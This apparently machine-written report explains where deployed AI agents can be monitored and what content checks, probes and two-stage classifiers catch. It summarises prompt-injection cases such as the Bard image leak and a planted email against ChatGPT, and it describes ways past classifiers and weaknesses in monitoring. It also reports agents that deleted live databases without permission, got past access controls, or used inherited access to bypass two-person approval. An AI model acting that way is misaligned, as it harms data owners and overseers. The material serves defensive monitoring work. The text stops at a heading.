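# Where to monitor deployed AI systems, and why logging every interaction is rarely possible

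## At which points can a deployed AI system be monitored?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means recording, checking or measuring what it does once people use it for real work. Developers test most systems before release, but mainly in controlled settings. Users bring requests and documents that no tester thought of, and a system built on a language model may respond differently when given the same input twice. Organisations therefore monitor these systems in operation as well. A monitoring point is any place in the system where someone can record, check or block the data passing through. It can be where text goes in, where text comes out, or at a step in between, such as when the system looks up an order or moves money.

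There are few settled methods for making that choice. Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the field for NIST, the US standards institute, which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), in March 2026. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 attendees, and heard from about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also gathered 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. They found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said, and others mentioned cost and logs scattered across many machines. The workshop evidence comes from notes of what practitioners said, so it cannot show how well any organisation monitors its systems, and the literature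 review stops at June 2025.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays stable across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of the system's interactions with people. Security monitoring identifies where the system is vulnerable to attack and misuse. Compliance monitoring compares the system with laws, standards and guidelines. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers broad downstream effects, including whether the system promotes human flourishing. The choice between watching prompts, responses and tool calls falls mainly under security monitoring, but the categories overlap. For example, the record of a single refund may reveal a software fault, a breach of consumer law or a theft.

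### An invented retailer

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. This agent can look up orders, issue refunds, send email and read web pages. It handles 1 million sessions a day, where a session is one customer's whole conversation. Each session contains 10,000 tokens of distinct text. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, often a short word or part of one. Ten sessions a day are seriously harmful. For example, a fraudster might persuade the agent to refund an order that somebody else placed, or the agent might email a customer's address to a stranger.

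These figures are all round numbers assumed for the arithmetic, and they don't describe a real firm. Together they give 10 billion tokens of distinct text a day and one seriously harmful session in 100,000.

### One request, step by step

A customer writes to a retailer that a kettle arrived broken, gives the order number, pastes a link to the maker's recall notice and asks for a refund. The first monitoring point is the user input, when the message reaches the retailer's application. A check here covers only what the customer typed.

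The model receives much more than that. The harness, the software between the customer and the model, builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the loop is the same in outline for a shop assistant. The harness sends the provider instructions, a list of available tools and a list of input items, where descriptions of permissions and the working environment come before the user's message. The provider's server then arranges these parts into the final prompt and supplies the content of the system message, which has the highest priority. So a retailer that logs everything its harness sends can still lack the exact text the model processed.

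The assembled prompt is therefore a separate monitoring point from the user input. Microsoft's security team describes input as "assembled context" in its guidance on observing AI systems, and recommends recording which components went into each run, where each came from and how much the organisation trusts it. In the kettle example, the components would include the refund policy and the earlier conversation.

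Some agents also have memory, meaning notes they keep from one session to the next. Memory needs monitoring both when the agent writes to it and when the harness reads from it. For example, if an agent saves a false note that a certain customer doesn't have to return faulty goods, that note can affect a refund weeks later, in a session where nobody typed anything suspicious.

The model now produces text. Many models first write out some reasoning, which can be monitored but has two weaknesses. First, the retailer may not be able to read it in full. In the interface that Codex uses, the harness receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that only the provider's server can decrypt. Second, even the full reasoning can only give an investigator a lead, and cannot establish why the agent acted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works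 on recording what agents do, points out that written reasoning is text the model emitted, not an observation of the computation behind its output. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions.

After the reasoning, the model produces either a final response or a tool call, which is a request to run a function or an outside service, with a tool name and arguments. Here the model requests the order lookup and passes the order number. The model cannot run the tool itself, so a check can still prevent the action before the harness runs it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent whose order-cancelling tool the developer has marked as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the run pauses and saves its state, a person or a policy approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes from where it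 stopped. The retailer could treat refunds in the same way.

Once the harness runs the tool, the tool's own records can be monitored too. The payment system's ledger shows whether money moved, even if the agent later tells the customer otherwise. Many organisations will not want to set up monitoring for every tool separately. They can instead route requests through a gateway, a server that records and checks traffic on its way to models or tools.

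The tool sends back a tool response, which the harness adds to the next prompt. An order record from the retailer's own database is fairly safe. The recall notice is riskier because anybody may have written the page, and it may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads and meant to make it act against its user or operator. A check on the tool response happens after the page arrives and before the model processes it.

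The model then runs again on everything so far. Bolin notes that Codex resends the whole conversation with each call, which is why the retailer's assumption specifies distinct text. If a session makes five model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 10,000, so it processes 30,000 tokens for 10,000 tokens of distinct text. A log that stored every prompt whole would hold the opening message five times. Saving only the last prompt can lose the early steps, because when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item the harness cannot read. An organisation that wants the early steps must therefore record them as they occur.

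The loop may run many times; a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it replies. In the kettle example, it ends after a few calls, when the model calls the refund tool and then tells the customer that the money is on its way. This final response is the last monitoring point. A check here can withhold the message but can't stop the refund, which has already gone through.

Commercial products cover only some of these places. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers guardrails, which are automatic checks that can block, alter or flag what passes, at four "intervention points": user input, tool call, tool response and output. The list doesn't include memory or written reasoning. The two tool points are still in preview and do nothing until a developer configures them. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a developer gives an agent a guardrail that filters violent content in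 user input and output but has no controls for tools. That guardrail completely overrides the one on the underlying model, and the agent's tool calls and tool responses are not scanned.

### Who can see each point

Three parties run parts of the retailer's system: the model provider, the retailer as deploying organisation, and the suppliers of any tools the retailer did not build. Each can record only what passes through its own part.

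| Monitoring point | Who can usually record it | What a check there can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Retailer; provider once the harness sends it | The model processing the message |
| Assembled prompt | Provider in full; retailer for the parts it sent | The model call |
| Memory | Whoever runs the store, usually the retailer | A bad note entering later prompts |
| Written reasoning | Provider in full; retailer often only a summary | The action that follows |
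| Tool call | Retailer, provider and the tool's supplier | The action itself |
| Tool | Whoever runs it | The action, if the tool has its own limits |
| Tool response | Retailer, provider and the tool's supplier | The model processing the content |
| Final response | Retailer and provider | The customer reading it |

The provider can see a tool's result even when the retailer runs the tool on its own machines, because the result is included in the next prompt. The provider cannot see anything the tool did that isn't included in the result. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider stores none of the text it sees.

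Whether a customer can block a tool call depends largely on who runs the tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which the customer's application runs, from server tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs. According to other Anthropic documentation, a server tool has usually finished running by the time the application receives the record of it. A retailer that replaced its own page reader with a provider's version could still log what came back, but it usually could no longer stop a request before it went out.

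A tool supplier has the narrowest view, often by design. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to AI systems, specifies that a tool's server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host application. An email supplier could therefore notice a thousand messages going to one address but could not tell whether any customer had asked for them. The retailer also cannot assume that the supplier is checking. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers only its built-in command tool, and that outside tools must enforce their own guardrails.

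The retailer, in the middle, knows the most about what the customer wanted and what the agent did in response. This is a practical reason for the retailer to do most of the monitoring, but it doesn't settle who should. Rao and colleagues list "Who monitors?" among their open questions.

### What monitoring does at a point, and how much it covers

At any of these points an organisation can record an event in a log, block it, or do both. Microsoft offers two settings for models, "annotate" and "annotate and block", but only "annotate and block" for agents. The choice matters because every check wrongly flags some share of harmless interactions, called its false positive rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, the retailer would flag about 10,000 harmless sessions a day. Recording them would give staff a long list to work through or ignore, while blocking them would cut short 10,000 customers' conversations.

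Blocking also depends on timing. A synchronous check can prevent an output or action because it finishes before either takes effect, while an asynchronous check comes afterwards and can only detect problems. The difference is easy to miss. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, checks on user input run by default alongside the model and its tool calls, which reduces the customer's wait. If the check takes two seconds and the agent reaches a tool in one, the tool runs before the check finishes. This hardly matters for an order lookup, but it does for an email, which can't be unsent. OpenAI recommends making the main agent wait for the check wherever the cost or risk of starting the agent first is too high.

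Logs can hold content, which is the text itself, and metadata, which is facts about the event, such as the time, the user, the tool name, the size or the result of a check. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, recommends logging a tool's name and the identifier of the call, but makes logging the arguments and results opt-in. It also recommends leaving prompts and outputs out of the log by default, because they are sensitive and often large. For production systems with those concerns, it recommends storing content separately, under its own access controls, and referring to it from the main log.

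Microsoft's security team, by contrast, wants organisations to log prompts, responses, tool arguments and the permissions in force. It says prompts and responses are often the earliest sign of a new kind of attack, but adds that privacy and legal duties should govern what organisations keep. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns defaults and the other a design for security. However, a retailer that uses standard logging with its default settings will learn that its agent called the refund tool at 14:02 in a certain session, but not which order it refunded or how much it paid. The retailer could spot a sudden burst of refunds in such a log, but couldn't distinguish a single fraudulent refund from the others.

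Single records are of limited use until they are linked. A trace links the records of all the steps in one task, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides a conversation identifier for this purpose. Microsoft's team advises keeping one identifier through the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread an attack over many turns that each look harmless. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found no reported protection against later alteration, so outsiders must trust whoever holds the log to be honest.

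Coverage has three levels: the share of interactions that the organisation records (captured), the share it examines automatically (checked), and the share a person reads (reviewed). If the retailer stores every session, runs an automatic check on a tenth of them and has staff read 500 a day, it captures 100 per cent, checks 10 per cent and reviews 0.05 per cent. The levels are not necessarily nested, since a synchronous check can examine a message that is then discarded and never captured. The shares may also vary by risk tier, a class of uses or actions that get the same monitoring because their possible harm is similar; refunds might be in a higher tier than order lookups. A percentage also means little without its unit. A firm that stores every customer message and final response, but no tool traffic, can truthfully report that it captures all its conversations, even though it has no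 record of what the agent sent to the refund tool.

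## Why do organisations watch prompts, responses and tool calls?

Advice on monitoring tends to name the same few places to watch. For chat systems, OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* stresses protecting user input and taking care with tool calls. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the non-profit MITRE, recommends logging models' inputs and outputs and, for agents, tool use and other intermediate steps.

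The argument for watching prompts, responses and tool calls is that risk concentrates there and monitoring them is practical. Untrusted material enters the system through prompts and tool responses, and harm to people and other systems begins with tool calls and final responses. The data at these points is readable text, unlike the computation inside the model, and there are few enough points for an organisation to monitor them.

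Harm often starts at one point in a system and takes effect at another. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this with two terms from software security. A source gives an attacker a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. If the invented retailer's agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, the page is the source and the refund tool is the sink. An agent with no tools for refunds or email could read the same page and do little worse than misinform a customer. The retailer can therefore check both web pages and refunds, and the refund check can stop an attack that the web page check missed.

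### Where harm enters

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and sorts the ways of attacking an agent into six types. The table matches each type to the place where an organisation could first read the harmful material.

| Way in | Where the material first becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's input | User input |
| Instructions in a web page or document | Tool response |
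| False data, such as a wrong payment detail | Usually the tool response |
| A tool's name, description or code | Assembled prompt for the name and description; code only at the tool |
| The agent's memory | Memory, then the assembled prompt |
| A backdoor in the model itself | Nowhere until the model produces something |

An organisation that logs only user input and tool responses would miss half of these. Nearly all of the harmful text passes through the assembled prompt, so the claim that untrusted material enters at a few points is roughly right for that prompt but wrong for the customer's typed message. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) also counts people inside the organisation as possible attackers. An insider can change the system's instructions or switch off the logging.

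The larger gap is harm without any attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records of agent-related events, including 92 failures that no attacker had triggered. Real harm followed in 87 of the 92. Some of these involved physical machines rather than language models, but among the failures of generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 34 of 38 also did real harm. No filter for malicious input could have caught these failures, because there was no malicious input. Security tests can hide this gap. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, plant an attacker's instruction in a tool response.

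### Where harm takes effect

The claim about effects holds up better, because an agent can change little in the outside world except by calling a tool or giving somebody an answer. In the same registry, the agent acted in 380 records, and a person acted on its output in another 36. In 69 more, the AI system was the target, and watching its calls and answers may reveal nothing about such an attack.

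A final response can also do harm before anyone reads it. MITRE describes a 2023 demonstration against Google's Bard chatbot, in which a shared document led Bard to include an image in its response. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so displaying the image sent the conversation to the attacker. Google has since fixed the flaw. To prevent the leak, a check would have had to examine the response's links as well as its wording, and finish before the response appeared on screen.

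### Readable text and few places

Text is easier to inspect than the numbers inside a model, but somebody still has to judge it. OpenAI says that recognising a well-made malicious message means recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Ordinary faults can be just as hard to see. Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in systems that combine models with other components in *Compound AI System Reliability*. In 22 per cent of the incidents, the output was correctly formatted and passed validation but had the wrong meaning.

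The claim that there are few places to instrument holds for a single agent that the organisation knows about, but is much weaker across a whole organisation. TechInformed reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82 per cent of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they hadn't known about. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey and had an interest in a high number. Even if the true share is half that, many organisations have agents whose prompts and tool calls nobody is recording, and a gateway can't record traffic that bypasses it.

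### Four cases

**Prompt.** There is little good public evidence of harm from a typed prompt, and the nearest recent case is about who sent the prompts. In 2024 the security company Sysdig found that criminals were using stolen credentials to sell access to cloud-hosted language models. MITRE, which catalogues the case, noted that the attack was still going on in April 2025. Sysdig estimated the worst-case cost to a victim at $46,000 a day for a single model. The text of the prompts might have looked ordinary, but Sysdig could study the attack through Amazon's logs of requests to its model service. An alert on unusual accounts or volumes could have limited the bill, but it would not have stopped the first requests.

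MITRE also records an exercise by researchers at the security company Zenity. They built a customer-service agent that answered an email inbox, then sent it messages whose wording made it look up private customer data and email the data out. The incoming message was the prompt, and a synchronous check on either it or the outgoing email could have prevented the leak. Microsoft, whose platform the researchers had used, fixed the problem.

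**Tool response.** In 2025 outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI, which has published an account of it. The user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee. One email looked like a routine follow-up from a colleague, but it said the assistant had permission to send the employee's name and address to an outside service. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

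The user's request was harmless, so checking user input would not have revealed the attack. The malicious text first appeared in the tool response, which contained the email from the inbox. OpenAI says that filters which classify incoming text as attacks or ordinary content don't usually catch attacks this well developed. The later request to send personal details to an unfamiliar address was easier to recognise. OpenAI's defence works at that stage, when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it. This case shows why an organisation would watch the sink even if it already watches the source.

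**Tool call.** In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database, and the founder learned of it only once the deletion was complete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's own report: "I deleted the entire database without permission". Kumar and colleagues note that this happened during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions, and that the agent ran several consequential commands without approval for each one.

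A check on the tool call could have prevented the loss, provided it finished before the command ran. Checking the prompt or the final response would not have, because the prompt contained the correct instruction and the response contained a confession made after the loss. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a similar case from April 2026, in which the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, far too quickly for a later review to stop it.

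Speed matters less when a leak can still be contained, but the people affected then need to be told. A September 2026 entry in PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* describes an OpenAI agent that got past access controls on an Australian government statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. No patient records were exposed, but notification took 84 days.

Paul and Nandy describe a company's question-answering system that gave bad answers for nine days. It found relevant documents by converting the question and every document into lists of numbers and comparing them. A scheduled job switched the documents to a newer conversion model while questions still went through the old one, so the average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system still retrieved the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from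 irrelevant material until a user complained.

The harm took effect in the final response, and comparing answers with questions might have caught it. Checking the retrieved documents could have caught it sooner. In their own test system, Paul and Nandy set an alarm for an average similarity below 0.62. The failing system was far below that, though each system needs its own threshold. Paul and Nandy collected their company reports from January 2024 to December 2025. The company is anonymous and the incident has no exact date, so outsiders cannot check the details as they can with the Replit case.

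### Counts of failures

A dataset that counted failures by monitoring point could show how concentrated the risk is, but no existing collection does this. The closest is Paul and Nandy's, which sorts 150 incidents by the component where the failure began: 38 in retrieval, 31 in the model's text generation, 29 in tools, 28 in the software that coordinates the steps, and 24 in passing data between components.

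The failures were spread fairly evenly, and about a third began in the coordinating or connecting software, outside the prompt, response and tool call. Some of these would still have shown up in an interaction log. In one, a malformed reply from a tool set off an endless loop of retries that cost $2,400 over a weekend. The log would have shown a long run of repeated calls. The sample is also uneven, with 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and the other 53 from a small number of organisations.

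*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) counts 189 items of evidence for agents misusing tools and 326 for failures of outside tools and services, but warns that these numbers do not measure how often each kind of failure happens. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* classifies 6,086 AI-related software vulnerabilities and assigns 363 to agentic systems, but a vulnerability may never have harmed anyone.

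Incident reports rarely contain enough detail to count incidents by monitoring point. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access for any of their 487 records, and for 390 they found no information in the sources on whether any safeguard had worked. They also warn that their counts reflect who publishes, and their largest source was one independent researcher's website. Wang, Zhu and colleagues could sort their 695 incidents into only two levels of autonomy, because reports seldom describe approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently. The claim that risk concentrates at prompts, responses and tool calls therefore rests on argument and individual cases.

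### What MITRE's catalogue links to logging

MITRE gives the most specific account of what logs at these points are for. In its entry on telemetry logging (AML.M0024), it recommends that organisations record inputs, outputs, tool use, data access, installation commands and the agent's identity, and it links this logging to particular attack techniques. Prompt logs can help identify prompt injection, whether the instructions come from the user or from retrieved material. Tool-call logs can reveal malicious calls, including those that destroy data or send it out. Logs of requests to the model can reveal attempts to extract confidential data or copy the model. MITRE adds that logging may deter attackers who want to stay hidden.

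These links record expert judgement about what logging could reveal, but don't include figures for how often it does. The catalogue also covers only attacks, so a mistake like Replit's is outside its scope. MITRE looks beyond prompts, responses and tool calls in a separate entry on protecting memory, where it recommends auditing security-relevant reads and writes and watching for an agent that repeatedly updates its own notes.

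### The case for monitoring everything

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It instructs operators to "Monitor all agent operations, including internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs", and lists memory, internal reasoning and decisions alongside prompts and tool calls. The agencies also want operators to log changes in an agent's identity and privilege, meaning the account it acts under and what that account may do.

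Organisations watch prompts, responses and tool calls partly because agents can start secondary tasks or create further agents in ways that operators cannot always see. Tools may also work outside the system's monitoring boundary, so a compromised agent could use one to move data out unnoticed. Organisations also want to compare what an agent says it intends with what it does, which requires some record of its reasoning.

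Their argument about privilege is the most persuasive. In one invented scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems and reviews that access only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. Each action comes from a trusted account, so the log looks legitimate. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a real failure with a similar weakness. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug in 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A log of tool calls would show the damaging command, but an alert on the inherited access could have come before it. Such alerts also take little work to monitor, since an agent's permissions should change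 far less often than it calls a tool.

The case for recording all internal reasoning is weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that long chains of reasoning make logs very large, and that much of the content is repetitive or useless for oversight. They recommend storage-efficient logging but do not say what to leave out, and they do not measure how many more failures full monitoring would catch. They also say that agent outputs are among the few concrete data points for monitoring behaviour, and they want security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. They therefore accept much of the case for watching prompts, responses and tool calls, but want monitoring to cover more than these.

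### Harm across many sessions

Some harms do not appear in any single interaction, even when an organisation records all of it. Paul and Nandy found that 51 per cent of the incidents they studied were silent, meaning that the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing every health check. Silent incidents took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

A similar failure could develop more slowly at the retailer. Suppose 2 per cent of its 1 million daily sessions end in a refund, or 20,000 a day. After a small change to the refund policy document, the agent becomes slightly more generous each day, and a month later it grants 23,000 a day. At $40 each, the extra refunds cost $120,000 a day. A reviewer reading any one of them would see a polite customer, a plausible complaint and an approval within the limit.

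The daily total rises by about 100 refunds each day. If sessions are independent of one another, chance alone typically moves it by about 140, so comparing each day with the one before would miss the trend. Comparing daily totals a month apart would reveal it easily, because the rise of 3,000 is more than twenty times the usual variation. A daily count of refund calls is enough for this, so the retailer needs neither a new monitoring point nor the text of the conversations. Other slow harms don't show up in a count. For example, to find out whether the agent refuses refunds more often to customers who write in poor English, the retailer would have to compare the content of thousands of conversations.

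## What do checks on prompts and responses catch and miss?

Most automatic checks on prompts and responses are content checks, which assess the wording or meaning of a text. A content check scores how likely the text is to be harmful and compares the score with a threshold. An organisation can set several thresholds. The invented retailer might allow customer messages that score below 0.6, flag those between 0.6 and 0.9 for staff to read later, and block anything higher.

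The right threshold depends on which mistakes the organisation most wants to avoid. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built checks for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and weighted each kind of mistake. They counted a given rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as the same rate of false alarms on legitimate security questions. The weights reflect how vastly ordinary prompts outnumber attacks, but a threshold set this way lets more attacks through.

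### Checking a response while the model writes it

Chat services usually display a response as the model writes it, so a check that waited for the full response would either come too late or make every user wait. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's solution, which later work has built on.

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying certain chemicals. They had a language model write example requests and answers for each category, then used these to train two classifiers. The input classifier scores the whole prompt. The output classifier gives a new score after every token of the response, estimating whether the complete response will be harmful. When that score passes the threshold,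 the system stops the response. It has to stop quickly because the user keeps any text already shown. During testing, a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. Those hours of human testing did not cover a later version, trained on chemical weapons only, which refused over 95 per cent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. The later version raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38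 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

### Prompt, response, or both together

A check on the prompt alone can stop a request before the model processes it, but it can't take into account the model's answer, which might have been a polite refusal. A check on the response alone covers what the user would receive, but a response can be meaningless without its prompt.

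Suppose someone asks the retailer's agent whether a named customer lives at 14 Mill Lane or 9 Park Road, and the agent replies, "The second one." The prompt alone doesn't reveal where the customer lives, since the person asking might be guessing. A check for personal details would find none in the response, which contains no name or address. Only the prompt and response together show that the agent has disclosed the customer's address.

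Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this combined placement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to Anthropic's 2025 work. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt, then scores the response in batches of tokens together with the prompt. Paid outside testers again tried to extract answers about weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

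That is about half the rate, but the difference could be chance. At the old rate, testers would have found about four on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The evidence is stronger when it includes two later systems that also score the response with its prompt. Across all three, testers found 8 serious weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The guarded models, the questions and the rewards changed between rounds, so the placement may not explain the whole drop. The new placement also used 50 per cent more computation at first, because a larger model now had to process every response.

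Even a check that covers the whole exchange cannot establish what the user intends. A homeowner and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock and want the same answer, so a check may wrongly flag harmless questions. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check prompts, it wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary ones but 14 per cent of harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

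A check on one exchange also misses earlier sessions, which might reveal a series of false claims, and anything that happens afterward. If the retailer's agent drafts a letter for somebody, the check covers the letter's wording but not who receives it or what they do with it.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and probes

The simplest content check is a fixed rule, such as a search for sixteen-digit card numbers or banned words. Rules take almost no computing power to run, and staff can predict what they will do. They work well for data with a fixed format but badly for anything that depends on meaning. For example, a rule that blocks the word "kill" would also block a gardener's question about killing weeds.

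Developers usually build a small classifier by further training a modest language model on labelled examples of one kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues preferred this to instructing a general model because training let them correct known weaknesses and reduced the computation needed.

A judge is a general language model that is given a written policy and a text, and decides whether the text breaks the policy. Its owner can change what it looks for by rewriting the policy. But Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service.

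A probe is a very small classifier that works on the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. An earlier Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size.

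Only whoever runs the model can use a probe, because nobody else has the activations. The retailer could write its own rules or pay for a judge, but if it rents a model from a provider, it depends on the provider for probes. Each probe is also trained for one particular model, so changing the model means training a new probe.

Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language-model judges on prompts about cyberattacks. On their weighted measure of error, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0 per cent, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.2 per cent, and the best probes scored about 2.5 per cent at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper's text ranks one probe above all the language models, but its detailed results put that probe behind both Flash and Pro. The uncertainty is wide enough that the order may not be meaningful.

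The design of the probe mattered far more. A basic probe, which averaged its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99 per cent of attacks in very long prompts because a few harmful sentences among hundreds of thousands of tokens barely moved the average. Designs that used the highest-scoring tokens instead could catch all of these attacks, but two of them wrongly flagged 44 and 82 per cent of harmless long prompts, because a long text offers many chances for a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

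### Cheap check first, costly check second

An organisation can combine these methods in two stages. A check that needs little compute scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better check that needs more compute, whose result is final. The first check can be oversensitive, because an exchange it wrongly flags is checked again before anything is refused. But a harmful exchange that the first check scores as safe never reaches the second.

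Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems. The table compares them with the two earlier placements.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
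| Two stages, probe first | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first two-stage system used a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the second-stage one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. Total cost fell 5.4-fold compared with the single exchange classifier, but a newer version of the second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself, so splitting the work produced only part of the reduction. The small classifier still processed all the traffic and made up about 77 per cent of the remaining cost.

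Replacing it with a probe removed most of that. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the final decision gave nearly equal weight to the probe's score and the classifier's. If the original classifiers added about as much computation as those of 2025, the final system would add roughly 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, where a system scores traffic without acting on it. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, it would have refused 0.05 per cent. They compare this with the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent. But their own version of the 2025 design refused 0.073 per cent, so much of the improvement came before the new placement and the two stages. The final system would also have refused slightly more than the two before it. All these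 rates include correct refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused can be no higher. If the checks refused 0.05 per cent of sessions, the retailer would turn away about 500 customers a day to look for ten harmful sessions.

A determined attacker can do more than the counts of weaknesses suggest. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found general ways past the first two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

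Google DeepMind's version relies more on the probe. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to the judge only if the score is in between. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though here too the ranges of uncertainty overlap. It cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

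*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated searches for software weaknesses, gives the arithmetic behind two-stage checks. Suppose 1,000 items include 50 bad ones. The first check, which takes little compute, catches 90 per cent of the bad items and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest, so it passes on 45 bad items and 285 harmless ones. A second, better check catches 85 per cent of the bad items it receives and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, which leaves about 38 bad items and 29 harmless ones. Staff have 67 items to read instead of 330, but the two checks together miss 12 bad items, while the first check alone would miss 5.

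Using a second check to remove false alarms works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same model with different instructions, they tend to fail on the same items, and the second check removes few of the false alarms. *Agentic Security* states that "two prompts to the same underlying model are not a cascade". A probe and a text classifier are a better pair. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, a probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

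A system can have more than two stages. For internal traffic, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

### Locating harm in long sessions

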